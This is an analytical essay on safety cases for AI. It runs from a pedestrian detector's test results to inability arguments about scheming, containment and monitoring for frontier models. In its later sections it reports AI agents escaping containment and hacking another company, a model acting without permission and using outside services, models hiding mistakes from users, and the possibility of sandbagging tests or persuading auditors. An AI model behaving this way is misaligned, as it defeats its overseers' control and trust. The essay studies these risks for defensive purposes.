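Each of the eight simulated figures appears in only one data set. The detector learned from two men and a woman, and the final test set contains another woman, a child and the construction worker. Engineers who had not worked on the model ran the final test. It gave these results:

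| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false positives, so SMIRK needed the safety cage to meet the false-positive limit. But with the cage, it fails the limit in the last row. Borg and colleagues report that it passes because their results table uses a limit of 3%. Their written requirement is that SMIRK misses the pedestrian in no more than one image out of five in 99% of sequences, so only 1% of sequences may have more misses than that. This failure matters because a run of misses is more dangerous than the same number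 of scattered ones.

The choice of score can also hide how much the cage worsens detection. With the cage, misses of nearby pedestrians rose almost eighteenfold, from 165 to 2,927, while average precision fell only from 0.995 to 0.976. Average precision was the only score the developers used to choose between versions of the detector.

To test the complete system, the developers divided each condition into a few ranges or types. They reduced the resulting 2,430 combinations to 25 scenarios that together include every pair of values. They also ran 13 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK started to brake for every pedestrian and never braked for a shape. By the 3/*n* rule, 26 shape tests without ghost braking would rule out only rates above about 11%, even if the tests were a random sample of real driving.

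The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. In one, it slowed from 11 to 3.11 metres per second within 15 metres. In the other, the test with the oncoming runner, the 20 metres between them were too short to avoid a collision. But if the car had braked as hard as in the first test, it would have hit the runner at less than 12 metres per second instead of almost 16, so something probably delayed or weakened the braking. The published timings don't show the cause, because they cover only the time from the radar's first report of an imminent collision to the start of braking, which excludes any delay from a late radar report or a slow brake.

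### How SMIRK treats unfamiliar images

The learned part of the safety cage is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. SMIRK's version compresses the area around the detected object by about 97%. It learned from the training images, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds a threshold, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and does not brake.

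At close range the autoencoder could not reliably tell a pedestrian from a cylinder, probably because few training images showed anyone so near. The developers therefore switch it off for objects within 10 metres. They also decided that an object, once rejected, stays rejected whatever later images show. The 3.2% in the table is a share of images. It may understate the problem because a single wrong rejection can stop SMIRK from braking for that person at all. SMIRK braked for the construction worker in every scenario that included him, but there were only four.

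All the misses the cage added were within 50 metres. At 70 km/h, a stationary pedestrian 78 metres ahead is four seconds away, so SMIRK should already have decided to brake before the cage becomes unreliable. At 40 km/h, four seconds is only 44 metres, which is inside the range where the cage makes its mistakes. A slower car is therefore more exposed to them, which is not obvious from the domain's simple limit of 70 km/h.

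Borg and colleagues admit several other gaps. Their simulator contains only what someone scripts, so the detector has seen very few objects other than pedestrians. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature. They have not worked out which parts of the safety case would apply to a real car, and in earlier work they found that similar scenarios can produce considerably different results in different simulators. The detector also misses children in about a quarter of images beyond 80 metres, which they count as outside the domain.

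### What changes without a driver

A driverless taxi cannot fall back on a driver as SMIRK does. Waymo had already opened its driverless taxi service to the public in ten US cities by early 2026, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026).

Paterson and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. The example is from 2025 and is simplified, like SMIRK, but it starts from a different place. The developers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then work out how often the car passes a sign. If the limit were one missed sign in 10,000 miles and the car passed 500 signs in that distance (both figures are invented), it could miss one sign in 500. From this and the number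 of images the car takes of each sign, they derive limits for the detector:

- It must detect a stop sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres.
- It may report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of images.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

SMIRK's limits are shares of images or sequences that nobody derived from a rate per kilometre, so its safety case cannot show how often a car on the road would miss someone. The stop-sign limits were derived from such a rate, but whether they are adequate still depends on the rest of the car. At ten images a second, a detector that only just met the second limit would report a false sign every ten seconds on average. That is tolerable only if another component waits until the detector has reported a sign in several images before it brakes.

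Paterson and colleagues next list levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden. These give 1,728 combinations, and the researchers want data for every one that can occur in practice. For fog, they increase the amount until the detector no longer meets its requirement, then compare that level with the fog the car is likely to encounter. The measured failure helps them decide where to set the boundary of the operating conditions. SMIRK's developers, by contrast, chose easy conditions first and tested the detector within them.

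So the failure list matters more in the stop-sign case than in SMIRK's. Waymo also states its aim in terms of risk. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites the company's *Building a credible case for safety*, whose title describes an approach to determining the "absence of unreasonable risk". A list of permitted roads and weather is not enough to reach that conclusion, even if the car always keeps to it. The company also has to know what can go wrong on those roads and how often.

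Conditions still matter, because a car without a driver has to detect when it has left them. The National Academies give the example of a car designed for motorways by day in good weather. It could use satellite positioning to confirm the road and computer vision to check for darkness, fog or rain. But if the vision system is a learned component, the check will also make mistakes, and fog might affect both the check and the pedestrian detector.

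Some monitors avoid this by checking only the car's own motion. *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes one for a car that drives itself in cities but requires a person to take over on request. The monitor tracks the speed, the steering angle and how fast that angle changes. If one of these passes a threshold, the monitor can disengage the driving system and alert the driver. This reliably catches a violent swerve, but it would not catch a failure to detect a pedestrian, because a car that drives steadily towards someone stays within all three limits.

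### How the two lists depend on each other

The safety cases for SMIRK and the stop-sign detector have the same basic structure. The list of safe operating conditions limits the situations analysts have to consider. Failure analysis covers what can go wrong within those conditions, and a monitor checks whether the car is about to leave them. Once the system is in use, engineers revise both lists based on reports of what happened.

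A change to one list usually affects the other. For example, extending SMIRK's domain to dusk would require darker images and a way to detect nightfall, but its developers would also have to reconsider the 7% limit on missed pedestrians. The safety case relies on the driver to brake for anyone SMIRK misses, and the driver also sees less at dusk, so a miss rate that was tolerable in daylight may be too high. Adding dusk to the operating conditions and rerunning the tests against the old limit would not reveal this problem.

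Using a system can reveal hazards that no one had listed. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, for which a team had written an AMLAS safety case. The team identified one hazard only during deployment, when it found that the system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue. An analyst who sorts outputs into right and wrong would count this as right. Because of this discovery, the team reassessed its original hazard analysis.

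The structure gives less protection when both lists come from the same source. SMIRK's developers decided which pedestrians belong in the domain from the simulator's object catalogue. They took the pedestrian figures for training and testing, and the non-pedestrian shapes, from the same catalogue, and they limited the test scenarios to ones they could script in the simulator. Anything missing from the catalogue is therefore missing from the conditions, the data and the tests, so comparing them would not reveal the gap.

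Neither the two lists nor the safety cage catches the case of a person lying on the road. On a real road, the car's developers would learn of the miss only from a collision, a complaint or a reviewer who happened to watch the recording.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend causal models of the system and its environment. They expect these models to support more rigorous claims that safety requirements are complete. A simple model of a missed pedestrian might link the person's posture to their outline in the image, and the outline to the detector's error. Whoever draws the model has to consider what else changes the outline, such as an umbrella, a pram or a wheelchair.

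SMIRK's safety case has a gap for wheelchair users. SMIRK's developers gave fairness a high priority, but the catalogue let them vary only gender and age, and their requirement covers only upright pedestrians, which leaves out anyone who is sitting. A wheelchair user on a sunny country road is within SMIRK's published conditions, but nobody has tested whether the car would brake.

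## General-purpose models, where neither list is natural

SMIRK's developers could state its task in one sentence and its operating conditions in a short table, but still left out wheelchair users. A general-purpose model, such as Google's Gemini or OpenAI's GPT series, has no fixed task. The same model drafts letters, writes software and searches the web, and people keep finding other uses for it.

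### Why both lists strain

To list safe conditions for a general-purpose model, a developer would have to state which requests are safe, from which people and with which tools attached. The developer may not control these conditions. Buhl and colleagues point out that deployment can mean giving access through an interface the developer runs, or publishing the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with the weights can run the model with any tools they like, and nobody can then enforce a condition on its use.

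Failures are hard to list for a general-purpose model because the harm depends on how the model is used and what it is connected to. Missing a pedestrian is a failure in any car, but the same wrong line of code can lose a student a few marks or, in a software update, crash millions of computers. A model that only produces text also becomes able to delete a database once it is connected to a command line.

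The model's own capabilities also change the list. Retraining may make SMIRK's detector worse at finding children, but it will not enable the detector to break into a computer. A new version of a general-purpose model may be able to do harm that no earlier version could, even if its developers neither intended this nor tested for it. OpenAI reported "novel failures" during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). Its tests before deployment had not captured them. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and then restored limited use. It attributes the failures to the model working for longer, which gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

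### Arguing from what every failure needs

An inability argument avoids most of the listing. It is an argument that a model cannot cause a given harm because it lacks a capability the harm requires:

1. Every way in which the model could cause the harm requires capability K. *(Completeness claim.)*
2. The model lacks K.

In a fault tree, K would belong to every minimal cut set, the smallest combinations of events that cause the harm. Write H for the harm and X₁, X₂ and so on for whatever else each combination needs. Then:

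- H = K·X₁ + K·X₂ + … = K·(X₁ + X₂ + …)

If the model lacks K, the harm cannot happen whatever the X's are, so the analyst does not need to know them. Complementing the formula gives a path set with a single member, "the model lacks K". An inability argument is therefore an extreme case of both lists, because every entry in the failure list includes K and the condition list has only one entry.

An inattentive driver almost plays this role in SMIRK's fault tree, but an attentive driver would not prevent every avoidable collision, because the brakes can fail. Likewise, an inability argument fails if even one pathway to the harm does not require K.

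Better tests cannot rule out a serious pathway that does not need K. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers estimate a 5% chance that their tests overlooked K and a 10% chance that such a pathway exists. The chance that at least one premise is false is then at most 15%, and perfect tests would still leave the 10%.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object more broadly that safety cases for advanced AI tend to present a model as safe because its developers found no problem with it at release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes fail to crash. They also criticise a published inability argument about cyberattacks for attaching evidence directly to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it.

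This is a fair description of how developers usually support the second premise. Still, a missing capability is more reassuring than good behaviour in a test, because a model that behaves well in the test may behave differently elsewhere, but it will not do something it is incapable of, either by choice or by accident. It is hard to establish that a model really lacks a capability, and how long that will remain true.

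### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues objectives that its developers did not intend. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the setting was use inside the company. DeepMind considered three threats: that the model might sabotage code, research or decisions. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

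1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth and situational awareness.
   - *Stealth* means acting without its overseers noticing. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be as stealthy as the best humans.
   - *Situational awareness* means knowing enough about itself and its surroundings to act on that knowledge. A basic level is necessary, according to what DeepMind calls expert consensus.
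2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, as its results on test tasks show.
3. It therefore could not cause severe harm in this deployment even if it were misaligned.

DeepMind called Gemini "almost certainly incapable" of such harm because it did badly on both sets of tests. It did not robustly show stealth at the level of the best humans, or reliably use knowledge of its situation to get around its constraints. According to its model card, an early version also stayed below DeepMind's alert threshold, which is meant to leave enough margin that models developed before the next round of tests should not reach the dangerous level either.

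The "or" in the second premise makes mistaken approval more likely than "and" would. Suppose each set of tests has a 10% chance of missing an ability that the model has, and the tests err independently. If a model has both abilities and the developers approve it for doing badly on either set, they will wrongly approve it 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). If they require it to do badly on both, they will wrongly approve it 1% of the time. DeepMind found poor performance on both sets, so its evidence was stronger than its argument required.

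But if a model deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, both sets would fail at once, just as three pedestrian detectors would if they shared a blind spot. A model needs some situational awareness to recognise a test, so the results would be least reliable for the models that the tests are meant to detect. Barrett and colleagues list the lack of proof against sandbagging among their main objections.

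### The external review

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to develop, so their favourable verdict on the method is not independent. They also followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

The reviewers first worked out their own set of pathways to harm, then compared it with DeepMind's. In some pathways, the model causes harm directly, such as by disrupting Google's services or helping with an attack on critical infrastructure. In others, a model might weaken the company's safeguards, or employees might rely on it so much that the safeguards decay, and a later model then does the damage. The reviewers also point out that unreliability alone could cause severe harm, even if the model is not misaligned,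 stealthy or situationally aware.

They cite as evidence two accidents that people caused under ordinary oversight. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case, a single change got through a privileged channel without anyone having to hide it, and the usual controls did not stop it.

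How much this damages DeepMind's argument depends on what counts as severe harm. DeepMind set no threshold, so Barrett and colleagues chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike's update meets it, but Knight Capital lost less than half of $1 billion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which neither accident seems to meet. The reviewers are right that nobody can assess the claim until DeepMind defines severe harm.

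Both cases were also mistakes, whereas DeepMind's paper is mostly about scheming. An employee who wanted to cause such an outage would have needed at least some concealment to get a harmful change accepted. But the reviewers understood from DeepMind that it had intended the wider claim and had assumed that oversight prevents severe harm whether or not a model is scheming. The CrowdStrike outage is direct evidence against that assumption. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim, since it only suggests that one well-placed change might be enough to cause severe harm, in which case a schemer would need much less stealth than the best human has.

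DeepMind's support for the first premise was thin. DeepMind described its evidence about employees as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph containing neither. In their view, the sources on situational awareness show that it matters to safety and comes in degrees, but do not show that a basic level is the right minimum.

They judged the tests somewhat less harshly, finding moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in actual use. The situational awareness tests covered a narrow range, and the stealth tests overlapped more than one would expect from their number. It was also unclear which tools and how much memory the model would have when employees used it.

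On first reading, the reviewers noted that a model needs no stealth where nobody is watching, a doubt that deserved more attention than they later gave it. It means that DeepMind's argument depends on the oversight around the model as well as on the model. The paper did not describe that oversight in any detail, or make clear whether "internal deployment" covered only DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers add that a model works faster than a person, produces more than people can check, and may make the same mistake in many places at once. Comparing a model with human employees could therefore be misleading.

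The argument also holds only for a short time. DeepMind expected it to apply to immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers point out that the company would meanwhile be trying to improve many of the abilities whose absence made the model safe. An agent is more useful if it understands its situation, and the planning and creativity that stealth requires are useful for other tasks too. The reviewers therefore want explicit limits on the argument's validity, defined by the model's version, its deployment and measured capability thresholds, along with specified events that would trigger a reassessment.

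Those limits are a list of conditions. An inability argument doesn't need a list of failures if its first premise is true, but someone must still write down where and for how long the model lacks the capability, and under what oversight that lack is enough.

The reviewers judged the paper by the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or meant it as research. If it was research, some of the gaps matter less. They also praised the paper's clarity and attributed its shortcomings to the state of the field. DeepMind had clarified the main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers' structured method may deserve less credit than they give it, since they had already noticed many of the problems on a first, unstructured reading.

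### Listing the pathways after all

If an inability argument has to exclude every pathway that does not need the missing capability, someone has to look for those pathways. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA, the method of identifying when each command in a system would be dangerous, to an existing sketch of a safety case. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, where the danger is that it sends confidential code outside. Other models and a human auditor check the agent's work.

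Mylius began with six kinds of loss and a threat model of 18 hazards, then followed one loss and one hazard through to possible causes. Three of the resulting scenarios show what the method adds:

- **The shutdown comes too late.** The team detects an attempt to send out code, but keeps the agent running because managers want the work finished. The security staff lack the authority to overrule them.
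- **The reset does not work.** Software orders the agent's memory wiped between tasks, and a bug prevents it. Nothing checks whether the wipe succeeded.
- **The auditor is wrong.** The agent persuades the auditor that a suspicious piece of work is harmless, and nobody reviews the auditor's decision.

The second scenario has the same flaw as the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island. None of the three scenarios depends on an unknown property of the neural network. An analyst can find them by examining the organisation around the model, which is the part that people designed.

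Mylius claims only that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, not that other systematic methods would miss them. The evidence supports no stronger claim, because the original sketch was never meant to be exhaustive and one author's additions to it cannot show how many hazards remain. To indicate how much work STPA takes, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers applied it part-time for five months to the reliability of the company's services. Google's engineers judged that the defects they found would have let the company prevent at least four major incidents, though they judged this in hindsight.

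According to Mylius, developers mostly identify hazards through workshops, expert discussion and forecasts, then organise their policies around a few categories. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for tracking a capability closely: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met these criteria. OpenAI put sandbagging, long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards in a second group, for which it was still developing threat models and tests.

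Requiring that a risk be measurable is reasonable, because a company cannot act on a threshold it cannot test. But this makes the list depend on what can currently be tested as well as on what is dangerous. The failures OpenAI saw in its long-running model in July 2026 seem closer to the second group than to the first. OpenAI's highest capability level, "Critical", is for models that could create unprecedented pathways to severe harm, which nobody can list in advance.

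Anthropic's policy from 2025 is closer to a conventional failure-based argument. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes the policy as requiring the company to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the "most immediate and relevant risks" from models with misaligned goals and explains how it has reduced them to acceptable levels. These two steps correspond to listing failures and mitigating them. A conventional argument would also claim that the list is complete, whereas the policy requires only the "most immediate and relevant" risks. Anthropic has since published reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed them in 2025 and 2026. Barrett and colleagues consider these reviews the closest precedent for their own, although they had much less contact with the developer.

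A risk assessment can also leave out a stage of the model's life. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies to models the company has released. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from models getting round oversight. Two months later, OpenAI had its most serious incident with models that it was still training and testing.

### Isolation as an operating condition

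A developer who cannot list safe requests can still limit what the model is able to reach. This gives a condition-based argument in which the conditions describe the model's surroundings instead of its task:

1. While the model stays in an isolated environment with approved tools, it cannot harm anyone outside. *(Completeness claim: the model has no other route to the outside world.)*
2. The barriers keep it there.
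3. If it gets out anyway, a monitor detects this and people stop it in time.

Such a list can be short, much like a program allowlist, and engineers can test the barriers. It differs from SMIRK's domain because an agent, unlike fog, can look for gaps. Given a difficult task, an agent may try many routes to a solution, including ones that its developers meant to close. Even if an older model stayed inside its barriers in every test, those results are little evidence that a newer model that can find more routes will do the same.

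In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past its internal controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident". The second premise was false, and the third did not prevent the harm. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, OpenAI realised that its safety assumptions had not been strong enough.

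OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models in research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, and let tasks resume only after assessing each one. A reactor's operators must do roughly the same when the plant falls below a limiting condition. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) that a significant number of tasks were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI also adopted a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious violation is false.

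OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying the July records. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had left their environment and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Like Uber's claim about the Tempe crash, this result comes from a case the developer already knew.

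A second incident gives better evidence because nobody had prepared for it. On 20 September a model in training reached the live internet through a network configuration error. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. By then the model had queried a public chatbot. The barriers had failed again despite two months of work on them, but the monitoring met most of the third premise's requirements. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Even with this control in September, most of the delay would still have come from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

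We cannot estimate a failure rate from these two incidents. OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour in September, including models that hid mistakes from users, but it described them as individual cases rather than a full account. A Good–Turing estimate would need a random sample of all the company's runs.

OpenAI then narrowed the conditions. In October it announced that it would train its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages and simulated sites, without access to the open internet (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο*, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier doubted that disconnecting data centres would improve safety enough to justify the trouble if only one company did it, since that company's researchers would in effect have to move into the data centres.

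The stored web should make the second premise easier to defend during training. It does not help much once employees use the model, because they give it access to the internet, internal messages and code. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on the model's alignment after deployment. A safety case for training therefore does not carry over to deployment.

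After deployment, the important condition is often that the model does only what the user has permitted. Barriers cannot fully enforce this, because a model with permission to edit files can edit the wrong ones, so the developer has to rely partly on the model's own behaviour. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that it had become less honest and worse at staying within its permissions. It would go ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turn to outside services even when that might be unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

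### OpenAI's proposal for training

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI on 29 September 2026, asks developers to write a structured safety argument before they train an advanced model by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model practises tasks and a grader rewards its successes. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

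The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, groups the technical measures under three headings:

| Part | What developers should do | Premise it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Review the training tasks, penalise cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests | The model does not try to leave its permitted scope |
| Containment | Have versions of the model from earlier in training attack the barriers, then close the gaps they find | The barriers hold |
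| Monitoring | Watch agents live, keep records that nobody can alter, and alert a person on call | Someone notices and stops the model in time |

The proposal also requires several senior managers to review the safety argument, and each can veto the training run. They include the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers who run the training answer for the argument in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. That rule addresses part of Mylius's late-shutdown scenario, because a manager under pressure can no longer keep a run going by doing nothing, although they could still acknowledge the alert and carry on.

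Containment supports a condition list, and the review of training tasks addresses known failure modes. But a developer could carry out every measure without showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal but has a similar concern. His outline of it includes an item on the completeness of the remaining risks, and he comments that he continues "to worry about the enumeration pattern". He doubts that all the measures together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also wants developers to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a barrier stops it, which would give them more data, since attempts are presumably more common than escapes.

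The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. Feakins and colleagues had criticised earlier work for the reverse, focusing on release with little about how developers had built the model. They would probably not be satisfied with a separate argument for each stage, because they object to dividing a model's life into separate safety cases. What a model learns in training affects how far anyone can trust it in use, so an argument about deployment needs the evidence from training.

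By 18 November, OpenAI had listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also concluded from the July incident that it should not rely on isolation alone. It continually tests its barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a demanding test against current models, but the next model may be better at breaking out than those used in the tests.

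Two of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since proposed that every developer show it has adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability level. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the first level's requirements would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

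A capability level of this kind could serve as the validity boundary that DeepMind's reviewers asked for. A safety case would expire when the model passed a measured value, however long that took. OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity in combination with other tests. Perplexity expresses how well a model predicts text. At a value of 10, the model is on average as unsure of what comes next as if it had to choose among ten equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values would be hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become better at planning, and perhaps at stealth, while its perplexity stayed the same. Outsiders also cannot check the values OpenAI has published, which come from internal code.
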